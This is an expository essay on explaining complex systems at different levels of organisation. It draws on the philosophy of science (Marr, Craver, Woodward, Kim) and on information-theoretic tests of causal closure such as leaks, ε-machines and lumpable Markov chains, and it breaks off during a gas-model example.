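# Explaining complex systems across levels of organisation

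## Levels, and what it means for effects to stay within one

Complex systems such as cells, brains, economies and computers consist of many interacting parts, and people describe them at several levels of organisation. Biologists speak of molecules, cells, tissues, organs, organisms and ecosystems, and engineers speak of transistors, machine instructions and programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) traces the biological version of the idea to biologists of the 1920s and 1930s who thought that living things owed their character to organisation, and who wanted to explain this without a non-physical life force. An explanation at one level usually works even though it usually leaves out almost everything about the levels beneath it. For example, neuroscientists do little particle physics, although neurons consist of particles. Philosophers,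 physicists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have all asked when an explanation may leave out so much, often using the same words for different things.

Computing gives the clearest example. When a script runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the computer's transistors. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) treat this independence as the defining feature of software. They call a level causally closed when interventions on its own variables (changes made from outside) are enough to guarantee particular outcomes for other variables at the same level. Setting a to 3 and b to 4 guarantees that c will be 7 on any machine that runs the script correctly. They suspect that living things may also have such levels, partly because coarse variables are easier to change. It is hardly possible to set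 the momentum of a single molecule in a glass of water, but it is easy to warm the whole glass, so an organism benefits if the coarse variables it can change are the ones that matter.

The example leaves unclear what a level is and what "does not depend on" can mean when c would have no value without the electrons.

### Four things called levels

In *Levels* (2015), the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver recommends asking, whenever someone talks about levels, what is being sorted into them, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items at the same level. People who use the word often answer all three questions differently.

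The simplest way to order levels is by size. A cell is larger than a molecule and smaller than an organ. The philosopher William Wimsatt conjectured in 1976 that nature is most regular and predictable at certain sizes, partly because different forces dominate at different scales. According to Craver, nobody has tested this, and things of very different sizes constantly act on one another. For example, a planet's gravity holds single molecules in its atmosphere, and a five-millimetre louse clings to a thirteen-metre whale. If levels were simply sizes, effects that cross levels would be common and unsurprising.

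Most textbooks order levels by part and whole. In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms and social groups. Everything at one level was supposed to consist of things from the level just below, and each level was to have its own science. Some fairly ordinary things don't fit this scheme. Blood counts as a tissue, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it contains water and vitamins directly, not just as parts of cells. A slab of marble is made of smaller pieces of marble, but that hardly puts the slab at a higher level. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (2022), the philosopher Christian List discusses the marble example, which he takes from Jaegwon Kim, and a more awkward one. A computer has both physical and computational properties, so it isn't clear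 which level the computer itself belongs to.

Levels of mechanisms are also based on the part-whole relation, but they include only the parts that contribute to the behaviour being explained. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce that behaviour. Craver's standard example is a rat learning its way through a maze. One component of that performance is the hippocampus, a brain region that forms a map of the maze. A component of the map-making is the lasting strengthening of connections between certain nerve cells, and a component of the strengthening is the opening of a particular receptor, a molecule in the cell membrane. These four levels are defined only for this behaviour. The hippocampus and the filtering units of a kidney can't be ranked by level, because neither contributes to the other's work. The arrangement of the parts also matters, since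 rearranging the cells of a hippocampus into a different shape could leave its mass unchanged but destroy its ability to process information.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, used "levels" in another sense. His three levels of analysis are the task, the algorithm and the implementation, and he illustrated them with a cash register. The task level covers what the register does and why. It adds rather than multiplies because the order in which a customer presents the goods should not affect the bill, buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. Only addition meets all these requirements. The algorithm level covers how the register represents numbers and the procedure it uses to combine them. It might use decimal digits, add from the right and carry. The implementation is the hardware, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same,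 as when a child does the same sum with a pencil.

In 1976 Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four nearly independent levels rather than three. The extra one, between algorithm and hardware, was the kind of mechanism that carries the algorithm out. Tomaso Poggio later recalled that their discussions had begun with the organism's behaviour as the top level, and that Marr insisted on replacing it with computation. The levels are only nearly independent because hardware influences the choice of algorithm, though it does not settle it. For example, nerve cells have thousands of connections each and wiring takes few resources in a brain, which favours procedures that do many things at once.

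Marr's levels differ from levels of mechanisms, though the two are easy to confuse. In levels of mechanisms, the lower-level things are parts of the higher-level ones, as the receptor is part of the nerve cell and takes up some of its space. The algorithm is not part of the addition in this way, because task, algorithm and hardware are, according to Craver, three ways of describing the same whole system.

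To cover both, and leave out mere size, we can define a level as a set of things and properties that can be described together and that are made up of, or realised by, things and properties at a lower level. Some philosophers doubt that nature itself comes in levels, but this definition only requires that systems can be described this way.

### Coarse-graining and realisation

A memory cell in a computer stores a single bit as a voltage. In this example, a voltage of 0.5 or more counts as a 1 and anything lower counts as a 0, though real chips use other figures. The rule that turns voltages into bits is a coarse-graining, meaning that it maps many detailed states of a system onto one higher-level state. If x is the voltage and z is the bit, then z = f(x), and f(0.6) and f(0.9) both equal 1.

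List proposes treating levels of description this way, as different methods of sorting the same possibilities into classes. Two possibilities fall in the same class when we cannot tell them apart using that level's concepts, and one level is higher than another when its sorting is strictly coarser. Levels therefore need not form a single ranking. With two memory cells, "the bit in the first cell" and "the bit in the second cell" are each coarser than the pair of voltages, but neither is coarser than the other. List gives biology and geology as a similar pair, both plausibly higher than physics but neither higher than the other.

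Realisation is the relation between a higher-level state and the particular lower-level state that makes it up on a given occasion. If the cell holds a 1 and is at 0.9 volts, then 0.9 volts realises the 1. The voltage does not cause the 1, any more than being 190 centimetres tall causes a person to be over 180. Craver borrows an example from an old cookbook, which apparently explained that microwaves make the molecules in soup rub together and that the friction then heats the soup. But the soup's temperature consists in the average energy of the molecules' motion, so the motion does not produce the heat as a further effect.

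Either 0.6 or 0.8 volts could have represented the same 1. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and it applies to much more than voltages. Danny Hillis and Brian Silverman, for example, used Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to build a machine that ran the standard unbeatable algorithm for noughts and crosses. Multiple realisability creates an asymmetry, since the voltage can change without changing the bit, but the bit can't change without a change in voltage.

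In a mechanism, the whole organised collection of parts does the realising, not any one part. For example, the body's salt balance can change while a kidney's contribution stays exactly the same, because other organs contribute too.

### Closed levels, leaks and cross-level channels

A level is closed when one can predict its future from its own past just as accurately as from the full detail of the level below.

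To make this exact, let X be the detailed process and Z = f(X) the higher-level one. Rosas and colleagues ask which differences between detailed histories make a difference to Z. They group two histories of X together whenever both give the same probabilities for everything that Z may do next, even if the two lead to quite different futures for X itself. Whatever differences remain between the groups are the ones that matter to the higher level. The level is closed if the history of Z already captures all of them, that is, if for every detailed history

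p(future of Z | past of X) = p(future of Z | past of Z).

Information theory turns this condition into a test that one can run on data.

Memory chips of the common kind lose charge, so a refresh circuit reads each cell many times a second and writes its bit back at full strength. Suppose that the cell in the example drains at 0.2 volts a second and that the circuit restores every 1 to 0.9 volts ten times a second. A cell that starts at 0.6 and a cell that starts at 0.9 then have the same future as far as the bits go. Both stay at 1 until a program writes something else, and the voltage adds nothing to the prediction. (This works only while the circuit keeps voltages away from the line. A cell at 0.51 would slip to 0.49 before the next refresh.)

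If the refresh circuit is now switched off, then after one second the first cell is at 0.4 volts and reads 0, while the second is at 0.7 volts and still reads 1. Both cells held a 1 at the start, so their bits did not distinguish them. This is a leak, which occurs when a lower-level difference affects later higher-level behaviour but the current higher-level description does not register that difference. Every leak involves two lower-level states that realise the same higher-level state but lead to different higher-level futures.

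"The same higher-level state" has to include the same higher-level history, or the definition will misclassify some closed levels as leaky. Suppose that every 1 starts at exactly 0.9 volts. Without refresh, the cell drops below the line just after two seconds, and anyone who knows when the bit turned to 1 can predict the drop without a voltmeter. The level is closed because the record of past bits is enough to make the prediction, even though the present bit alone is not. It leaks only if some 1s start at 0.9 volts and others at 0.6, and the bits give no sign of which is which. A level can also be closed without being perfectly predictable. If cells flipped at random once in a million seconds, whatever their voltage, the bits would be slightly unpredictable, but knowing the voltages would not improve the predictions.

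The bit still depends on the charge, as everything at a higher level depends on what realises it. If the cell drains completely, it no longer holds a 1. This kind of dependence doesn't count as a leak, because if it did, every level would leak everywhere and the word would be useless. Likewise, c is independent of the electrons only in the sense that, given the values of a and b, c is the same whichever of the many possible arrangements of electrons carries them.

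An engineer can still change the bit through its parts. Suppose she uses a probe to lower the voltage from 0.9 to 0.1. The bit turns from 1 to 0, and a sum that uses it comes out wrong. Her change reached the higher level through a cross-level channel, which is any route by which a change at one level shows up at another. Leaks are one kind of channel, and deliberate changes to the realising parts are another. Her change is not a leak, because the higher-level state itself is now different, the difference appears at once in the higher-level description, and the cell behaves from then on like any other 0. If she had lowered the voltage only to 0.6, the bit would have stayed 1. Nothing further would happen with refresh running, but without it the 1 would fade too early, and she would have made use of a leak.

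Channels also run downwards, since typing a new value for the variable *a* rearranges charge in the hardware. The phrase "shows up at" is deliberately neutral about causation, because Craver thinks it awkward to say that one level of a mechanism causes changes in another when a part's activity is already included in the activity of the whole. For example, the opening of the receptor is part of the process that strengthens the connection between two nerve cells, and it causes the strengthened connection at the end of that process.

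In some cases, whether an effect stays within a level depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose a particle from space strikes a memory cell and flips its bit from 1 to 0. If the particle counts as outside the computer, it has changed the bit through the charge, much as the probe did. But if the detailed description already includes the approaching particle, then a moment earlier there were two possible detailed states, one with the particle and one without. Both realised a 1 but had different futures, so the flip is a leak. Either boundary is acceptable, but an argument that switches between them is mistaken.

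### Two senses of "opaque"

Calling a lower level "opaque" from above can mean that it is irrelevant to someone explaining the higher level. It can also mean that a system cannot find out about its own lower levels. Douglas Hofstadter observed in chapter X of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that programs generally have no access to the levels they run on. For example, a program can add a and b and print the result, but it cannot report which transistors did the adding.

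Whether a program can access a physical detail is a separate question from whether that detail affects the program's result. Many processors have a temperature sensor that software can read, but the temperature does not affect the value of c as long as the chip works normally. In the memory without refresh, the voltage of a cell determines whether the bit survives, but the program has no instruction for reading that voltage. An engineer can measure it with a voltmeter, so a detail that is inaccessible to the system can still be used to explain the system from outside.

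In a closed level, two voltages that give the same record of bits will never cause later bits to differ, so a program with access only to the bits cannot tell the voltages apart. If the level leaks, the program has something to go on, because a 1 that fades early is evidence of a low starting voltage.

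## Choosing the level at which to explain

A computer can have more than one closed level. Its bits may form one and the variables of a running program another. An accountant explaining a wrong total on an invoice can't decide which level to mention just by knowing that both are closed. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for choosing, and have mostly tried them on very small examples.

### The peg and the pigeon

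In his 1975 essay *Philosophy and Our Mental Life*, Hilary Putnam imagined a rigid board with a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch wide, goes through the square hole but not the round one. A physicist with unlimited computing power could treat the peg as a lattice of atoms, calculate every path it might take, and find that some paths lead through the square hole but none through the round one. Putnam thought this would be either a terrible explanation or no explanation at all. The short explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid, the peg is narrower than the square hole, and its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too wide for the round hole. The same explanation works whether the peg is made of steel or ivory.

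Elliott Sober objected in 1999 that the atomic calculation does explain the result, and that it can also explain why the peg is rigid, which the geometric explanation depends on but doesn't explain. In his view, the higher-level explanation covers more cases, the lower-level one goes deeper into each, and both are useful in science. Putnam's verdict depends on the exact positions of the atoms being irrelevant, and the example doesn't include a way to test whether they are.

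Stephen Yablo's 1992 example comes closer to a test. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet target. Yablo prefers to say that she pecked because the target was red, since "because it was scarlet" wrongly suggests that the shade mattered. He calls a cause proportional to its effect when it includes enough to produce the effect and nothing more.

The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) attributes to Yablo the view that the scarlet claim is false. The philosopher of science James Woodward reads him as holding only that it is the worse of the two claims, which is easier to defend. In *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018), Woodward counts X as a cause of Y if at least one intervention on X would change Y. Replacing the scarlet target with a blue one would stop the pecking, so the scarlet colour is a cause. The claim is still deficient because it leaves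 out that Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target.

*Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (Gebharter, 2023) discusses how to measure what an explanation leaves out. As a simple illustration, suppose an experimenter shows Sophie, a pigeon that pecks only at red, eight colours equally often, four of them shades of red. She pecks half the time, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether she will peck. Learning whether the target is red removes the whole bit. Learning only whether it is scarlet removes about 0.14 of a bit, because the answer is no seven times out of eight, and she still pecks at three of the seven remaining colours. Learning the exact shade also removes the whole bit, but recording the shade takes three bits, while recording whether the target is red takes one.

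The exact shade, together with a list of which shades make Sophie peck, therefore explains the pecking as fully as "red" does. Woodward accepts this. Proportionality rules out "scarlet or not" because it is too narrow, but it doesn't require the coarse variable "red or not", so anyone who can manage the longer list may use that instead.

Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that criteria of this kind can recommend explanations at too low a level, or at one so high that they are nearly empty. One of her counterexamples is a variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so every change in the cause goes with a change in the effect, as Woodward's earlier definition of proportionality required. But the variable gives no information about any other colour. Woodward conceded the point and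 changed the definition. Under his new definition, the better of several causal claims about the same effect is the one that shows more fully what the effect depends on, so "red or not" is clearly better than "scarlet or cyan".

Her other counterexample involves an explanation that is too broad. Suppose that Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her chin or electrically stimulates her cerebellum, a part of the brain. "The target was red, or someone tickled her, or someone stimulated her cerebellum" covers more of the conditions for pecking than "the target was red", but it is a very poor explanation of this particular peck because it barely narrows down what happened. Woodward replies that these are three variables, since an experimenter can set each one independently. A blindfold would stop red targets from causing pecks but leave tickling as effective as before, and a single combined variable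 cannot represent that difference. Shades of red can be grouped because they are values of one variable, since a target can't be scarlet all over and crimson all over at the same time. This reply resolves the pigeon case, but Woodward offers no general account of when to merge variables, so that decision still takes some judgement.

### Stability and irrelevant detail

Woodward also asks how stable a causal relation is, meaning how far it holds when background conditions change. Sophie's habit is moderately stable. It might fail if she had just eaten or the light were too dim for her to see colours. The geometrical explanation of the peg holds for wood and steel in any ordinary weather, but not for a wax peg on a hot day.

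This criterion seems to favour physics over everything else, because the laws governing the atoms hold for warm wax too. Franklin-Hall and another philosopher, Brad Weslake, raise this objection against Woodward. They argue that if we ignore human limits on calculation, a complete physical explanation is always better by his standards, because it answers every question that a higher-level explanation answers about what would have happened in other circumstances, and many more.

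Woodward argues that an explanation has to show what depends on what, and that implying the result in principle isn't enough. Richard Feynman had helped create the theory of electrons from which superconductivity presumably follows, yet in the mid-1950s he remarked that he did not understand why it occurred. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later received a Nobel Prize for showing what it depends on. Likewise, nobody explains a fall in share prices by pointing out that it must follow from particle physics.

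This partly replaces the question of which explanation is best with the question of which one people can produce. Woodward claims only that, in favourable cases, a higher-level explanation would be no worse than a complete physical one would be, if somebody had one. Whether a case is favourable depends on the world, and he uses the idea of conditional irrelevance to describe the favourable ones.

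Suppose a higher-level variable X and a finer detail Y can each make a difference to an effect E. Y is conditionally irrelevant to E, given X, if no intervention that changes Y but not X would change E. In Sophie's case, E is the pecking, X is whether the target is red, and Y is the exact shade. The shade matters in general, since changing it from scarlet to blue stops her pecking. But as long as the target stays red, changing the shade doesn't affect her pecking.

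A gas in a container is a more realistic example. Its pressure depends on how its molecules move, and describing them completely takes an enormous number of quantities. For a given temperature, volume and amount of gas, nearly every arrangement of the molecules leads to the same large-scale behaviour. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, which means that an arrangement picked at random has zero probability of being one of them. A few large-scale variables can therefore explain the pressure without a description of the molecules.

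In 1999 the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff discussed a simple program that produces realistic fluid flow although it omits most of what the fluid's constituents do. They pointed out that if such omissions usually ruined a model, modelling a bulldozer would require modelling its quarks. Woodward cites them because they claim that nature happens to make a calculation from the quarks unnecessary, without claiming that the bulldozer-level explanation would be superior to it.

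A system may have no manageable set of coarse variables that makes the remaining detail irrelevant. In that case nobody will find a good higher-level explanation, however useful one would be. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's idea, allows for intermediate cases, in which a higher level is partly autonomous because only some lower-level details matter. Woodward thinks psychology is probably like this. Facts about nerve cells seem to affect behaviour even when the psychological facts stay the same, so an explanation that uses both will often be better than a purely psychological one.

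Weslake has a different account of what makes higher-level explanations good. The law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas would hold even if the molecules obeyed Newton's mechanics, which real molecules do not. He thinks the law is a deeper explanation than the quantum-mechanical one because it holds in more possible situations. But it would also hold in a world where little men pushed the molecules about in the right pattern, and Woodward reasonably asks why that should help to explain anything about actual gases. The explanation depends instead on the true physics of gases having some general features that are sufficient for the law, which makes the other details of that physics irrelevant.

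Conditional irrelevance concerns one effect at a time. A closed level is more demanding because lower-level detail must be irrelevant to everything that happens next at the higher level.

### Where to look for a level

These criteria compare variables that somebody has already proposed. William Wimsatt's account of levels is more helpful for finding candidates. He sees levels as places where regularity is concentrated. In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt (1994) imagines a graph that plots the regularity and predictability of things against their size. He expects a series of peaks, for instance around atoms and around molecules, with dips between them. Each peak belongs to a family of things that are usually similar in size and interact mostly with one another. People, for example, deal with other people, tables and cars, and hardly ever with somebody's individual cells. Someone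 explaining a thing's behaviour should therefore look first at other things on the same peak.

Wimsatt argues that the peaks aren't set by convention. One could declare a new level every time two similar objects join, so that levels contained one, two, four, eight objects and so on, but few regularities in nature follow this scheme. A fertilised egg divides roughly like this at first. Then the cells stop dividing in step, some die, and it begins to matter whether a cell is inside or outside the growing mass. Adult organisms show no tendency to have a number of cells close to a power of two.

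Size matters because several forces tend to become important or negligible together as things grow. A speck of dust and a bacterium have little in common except their size and mass, yet both jiggle in water in the same irregular way. But size alone doesn't determine which forces matter. A black hole as small as a bacterium would not jiggle, because it would be too massive for individual water molecules to move it noticeably.

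Wimsatt draws another criterion for ranking things by level from this case. The black hole responds only to the overall distribution of matter around it, while a nearby molecule responds to that particular black hole. If one thing affects a second only as part of an average, but the second affects the first as an individual, the second is at the higher level. This criterion can rank two things even when neither is part of the other, which the part-whole relation cannot do.

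Wimsatt had already proposed the peaks in his 1976 conjecture about regularity and size, and Carl Craver's complaint that nobody has tested the conjecture still seems fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it is unclear which regularities to count, and how to count them at a given size. Wimsatt's defence is that we should believe in a level, as in anything else, when several independent ways of detecting it agree, so no single criterion has to be sufficient. But he thinks the peaks become broad and irregular at larger sizes, and that much of psychology and social life is a "causal thicket", with connections running in so many directions that no arrangement into levels fits it. His account is probably best taken as advice on where to begin, and it helps economists and psychologists much less than it helps chemists.

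### Does the lower level do all the work?

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument threatens higher-level explanations because it seems to show that higher-level states cause nothing. When a thirsty woman reaches for a glass, some pattern of activity in her nerve cells realises her thirst. Kim assumes that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, which for the movement of her arm is the nerve-cell activity. He also assumes that no event has two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as two bullets hitting a victim at the same moment. Finally, her thirst is distinct from this pattern of activity, since other patterns could have realised it. It follows that the activity, not her thirst, moved her arm.

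The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that if people's deliberations and decisions never cause their behaviour, it is hard to see why anyone should hold them responsible for it, and psychology could not explain what they do. The premises of the argument against mental causation don't seem to depend on anything special about minds. A similar argument would imply that the bit in a computer's memory has no effect, and that only the voltage does.

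Yablo's example of Sophie the pigeon suggests a reply. Being scarlet is a way of being red, so a target's red colour and its scarlet colour are not rival causes of Sophie's pecking, as two bullets could be rival causes of a death. Similarly, the thirst and the activity that realises it are not separate in the way that two bullets are.

In 2009 Christian List and Peter Menzies went further. They argued that a cause must make a difference, meaning that the effect occurs when the cause is present and would not have occurred without it. If a slightly different pattern of activity had realised the woman's thirst, she would still have reached for the glass. The exact pattern therefore fails the second condition, while her thirst meets both, so here the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. If her arm would have moved only with that exact pattern, the lower-level cause would exclude the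 higher-level one instead. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) finds two problems with their account and replaces it with one closer to Yablo's, but the new account still allows for higher-level causes.

Kim can answer that these replies change the meaning of "cause". He meant something that produces its effect, as a push produces a movement, and in that sense it remains plausible that the nerve cells do all the producing. This part of the dispute looks unlikely to end soon, but somebody can choose a level without settling it, because the choice is based on what the effect depends on. Even if the molecules of a gas produce all of its pressure, a physicist still has to find out which differences among them would alter that pressure, and molecular physics shows that most would not.

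### Molecules as the real explanation

John Bickle bases his objection on laboratory practice. In *Philosophy and Neuroscience: A Ruthlessly Reductive Account* (2003), he argued that neuroscientists explain behaviour by finding the molecules responsible for it. Once they have found these molecules, he argued, the psychological account no longer explains the behaviour, though it is still useful for showing researchers where to look.

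The memory research he draws on makes this attractive. In 1994 Alcino Silva and colleagues reported on mice bred without the main forms of CREB, a protein that switches genes on. The mice received a shock in a chamber. When they returned to it half an hour later, they froze in fear much as ordinary mice do, but a day later they froze far less. The experiment suggests that cells must switch on genes to form a lasting memory but not a brief one. A psychologist who says the mice failed to "consolidate" the memory seems to name the failure without explaining it.

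Bickle has a good case for this effect, because the state of the protein explains why the memory lasted half an hour and not a day. But the protein can't explain why an ordinary mouse freezes in this chamber and not in another, since the mouse has the same working CREB in both. The mouse freezes in only one because of what it has learned about the two chambers. CREB also works in many other tissues, including the liver, where it helps regulate sugar production. It contributes to memory only because of the cells it is in and the way they are connected, as we would expect from Craver's account of mechanisms.

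Reductionists are right that what the mouse has learned is itself an arrangement of molecules. But anyone who explains the learning this way has to group together all the arrangements that count as having learned the same thing, and that grouping is a coarse-graining. Bickle's examples show that the right level is sometimes much lower than psychologists suppose, but not that it is always the same one.

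### Explaining without levels

Other critics think the word "level" itself does harm. Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, argues that philosophers can use scale (how large things are or how fast they change) and composition (what is part of what) for everything they want from levels. He mainly criticises levels of mechanisms, which he considers the best account available.

In Craver's example of the rat in the maze, his account does not put all the relevant receptors together at the molecular level, where one would expect to find them. Receptors in different kinds of nerve cell are parts of different smaller mechanisms, and the account gives no sense in which these receptors are at the same level. The parts therefore form a branching tree with no layers running across it. Eronen also searched ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience* and found the phrase "cellular level" in fewer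 than 3.5 per cent of the articles. That is weaker evidence, since people can rely on an idea without using its name.

Angela Potochnik and Brian McGill argued in 2012 that layers would require nature to be uniform, with things of one kind always composing things of the next. But organisms differ in what they are made of. A blue whale has organs, while a yeast cell has a nucleus and mitochondria, and the whale also contains gut bacteria, which are organisms themselves. Potochnik, in *Our World Isn’t Organized into Levels*, adds that the usual ways of ranking things give conflicting results. An elephant and a particle of waste can both be parts of one ecosystem, despite their vast difference in size. A sodium ion can be part of an elephant or of a glass of salt water. A larger event can also be faster than a smaller one. The solder in a single joint of a water pipe deforms over many years,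 but the whole network may fail suddenly once enough joints have weakened.

These examples are hard to reconcile with the view that levels form a single hierarchy for all of nature. Replacing levels with scale also has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on levels points out that cells come in many sizes, so no single size could stand in for "the cellular level". Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, note that any scale puts everything in one order, whereas some levels of explanation can't be ranked against each other.

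They also describe a use of levels that doesn't require a hierarchy. If one person says that lightning started a bushfire and another says that a discarded match did, at least one of them is very likely wrong. But if the second person instead cites the effect of climate change on extreme weather, both can be right, because the two explanations are at different levels and add to each other. Woodward treats talk of levels as shorthand for local claims about which details are irrelevant to what, and the critics' objections don't refute such claims.

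### Fixing the effect and checking the choice

Someone explaining an effect can therefore leave the dispute about levels open, but they must say exactly what the effect is, because the right level depends on it. "Red" is enough to explain why Sophie pecks at all. If she pecks harder at scarlet than at crimson, explaining how hard she pecks requires the specific shade. Similarly, the geometry of Putnam's peg explains why it won't go through the round hole, but the force needed to split it depends on the grain of the wood, or on flaws in the metal if the peg is steel.

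The purpose of the explanation can narrow the choice further. According to Ross, biologists cite causes that provide information about control over the outcome, and they prefer those that offer more control. A pigeon's owner, for example, can change the colour of a target more easily than the state of the bird's nerve cells. A drug company working on memory will want to know about the protein.

Once an investigator has specified the effect to explain, she can test her choice of level by experiment. She holds the proposed higher-level variables constant, changes the detail beneath them, and sees whether the effect changes. For Sophie, this means showing her different shades of red. For a computer's memory, it means storing 1s at different voltages and reading the bits later. If the bits all come out the same, "the cell held a 1" is a sufficient explanation of what the program read; otherwise,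 the explanation has to include the voltage.

A successful check covers only the kinds of detail the experimenter varied, and only over the range she tested. If she never started a cell close to the line between 0 and 1, she would miss the failures that occur there. A failed check is often more informative. If Sophie ignores one shade of red, the variable needs a narrower boundary. If she ignores every shade on some days and none on others, the colour variable may be well chosen, and the missing variable is probably something like hunger.

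## Testing whether a level can be predicted without the detail beneath it

Testing a whole level for closure one effect at a time, as with Sophie's pecking, would be very slow. Information theory provides a faster test by expressing the size of a leak as a single number, which anyone can estimate from a long enough recording of the detailed system.

### Measuring a leak in bits

The number is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an event has probability p, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is

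H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. For a fair coin toss this is 1 bit. For an event with a 10 per cent chance it is only 0.47 bits, because anyone who bets against the event will usually be right. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y. I(X; Y | W) is the same reduction for someone who already knows W.

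Let X again be the detailed process and Z = f(X) the higher-level one. The level is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

however far ahead one looks. The right-hand side can't be the smaller of the two, because anyone who has the past of X can work out the past of Z. If it is larger, the difference is the leak.

Whole histories are awkward to handle, so it is easier to begin with a single step:

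I(X_t; Z_{t+1} | Z_t)

The one-step leak is how much knowing the present detailed state, X_t, improves a prediction of the next higher-level state, Z_{t+1}, over a prediction from the present higher-level state, Z_t, alone.

Suppose a system has three detailed states. States 1 and 2 form block A, and state 3 forms block B. If the system has a 0.1 probability of leaving A at each step from either state, then knowing which of the two states it is in doesn't help predict the next block, so the leak is zero and the level is closed.

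Now suppose that the system leaves A with probability 0.1 from state 1 and 0.3 from state 2, and that the two states are equally likely. Someone who knows only that the system is in A expects it to leave with probability 0.2, so her uncertainty is H(0.2), or 0.722 bits. If she also knows the state, her uncertainty is H(0.1) = 0.469 bits half the time and H(0.3) = 0.881 bits the other half, which averages 0.675 bits. The difference, about 0.047 bits per step, is the leak given A. Knowing the state removes about 6.5 per cent of her uncertainty. Block B has only one state, so the leak given B is zero.

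The one-step figure ignores what an observer could learn from the past. Suppose the system never moves directly between states 1 and 2, and that from state 3 it moves to state 1 with probability 0.1 and to state 2 with probability 0.3. In the long run it still spends a third of its time in each state. A long stay in A then suggests that the system is in state 1. When the system has just arrived in A, it has a 0.25 chance of leaving at the next step, but after ten more steps there the chance falls to about 0.14. For an observer who uses the whole record of As and Bs, the leak is about 0.035 bits rather than 0.047.

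In some systems, the record removes the leak completely. Rosas and colleagues describe a system that cycles through four states in the order a, b, c, d, while the observer sees only A for the first two and B for the others. After an A, the next letter is equally likely to be A or B, but the exact state determines which, so the one-step leak is a full bit. An observer who also remembers the previous letter can predict the next one perfectly, because AA is always followed by B and BA by A. The level is therefore closed despite its one-step leak. The same is true of the memory cell without refresh in which every 1 starts at exactly 0.9 volts.

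### Two machines for one process

Rosas and colleagues also ask what structure a closed level must have. They start from causal states. Two pasts of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that may follow, since telling them apart would not improve any prediction. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine), which is the simplest model that predicts the process as well as possible. It is a machine in the sense that each new input moves it from one internal state to the next.

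A higher-level process Z has two machines of this kind. Its ε-machine is built from the past of Z. What Rosas and colleagues call its υ-machine (upsilon-machine) is built from the past of the lower-level process X, but keeps only the distinctions that help predict Z's future.

In the three-state example without a leak, both machines have two states, A and B. In the leaky version, the υ-machine has three, because states 1, 2 and 3 each give a different chance of seeing B next. The ε-machine needs infinitely many, one for B and one for every possible length of stay in A, and it still predicts less well than the υ-machine. Someone who studied only the As and Bs might conclude that the system has a long, complicated memory, when in fact it has a state that the letters don't show.

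A level is causally closed, in the formal sense, when the states of the two machines match one to one. The first of the paper's three theorems proves that this is equivalent to information closure, which only requires the two levels to give equally good predictions. The υ-machine groups detailed histories as coarsely as possible without losing any information about the future of Z. If the causal states of Z predict that future equally well, they must make every distinction that the υ-machine makes. They also make no unnecessary distinctions, so the two sets of states must match.

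Computational closure is a separate condition, which holds when merging states of the ε-machine of X gives the ε-machine of Z. The second theorem is that every causally closed level is also computationally closed, provided that Z depends only on the present state of X. A scientist who has a good model of the detail can then merge its states to get the higher-level model, instead of building one from data.

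The reverse isn't true, as another of their examples shows. A system has four states, with 1 and 2 forming block A and 3 and 4 forming block B. From states 1 and 3 it always goes to A, and from 2 and 4 it always goes to B, landing on either state of the block with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the record of As and Bs looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Its ε-machine has one state, which we can get by merging all the detailed states, so the level is computationally closed. But anyone who can see the detailed state knows the next letter for certain. The leak is one bit, the largest possible for a choice between two letters, so computational closure doesn't show that the detail can be ignored.

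The third theorem connects these ideas with the older study of Markov chains, processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Coarse-graining usually destroys this property, as it did with the leaky blocks, where the length of the stay in A began to matter. A chain is strongly lumpable if, within every block, all states have the same total probability of moving to any given other block. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives the main result, due to John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, that the coarse process is a Markov chain for every possible starting distribution if and only if the original chain is strongly lumpable. The original chain is weakly lumpable if the coarse process is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution, as in the coin-toss example.

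Causal states always form a Markov chain, even when the process they come from does not, so lumpability can be applied to them. Rosas and colleagues show that strongly lumpable groupings of causal states correspond to causally closed levels, and weakly lumpable groupings to computationally closed levels. The result for strong lumpability assumes that the chain can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period. Strong lumpability depends only on the transition probabilities, so a causally closed level stays closed however the system starts, whereas a slight shift in the starting distribution can remove computational closure.

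### A gas and a memory

Rosas and colleagues apply the theory to several standard models, including the Ehrenfest model of a gas of n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a molecule chosen uniformly at random moves to the other chamber with probability q. The detailed state records which chamber each molecule is in. For 40 molecules, there are about 1.1 trillion detailed states, but the number of molecules in the left-hand chamber has only 41 possible values.

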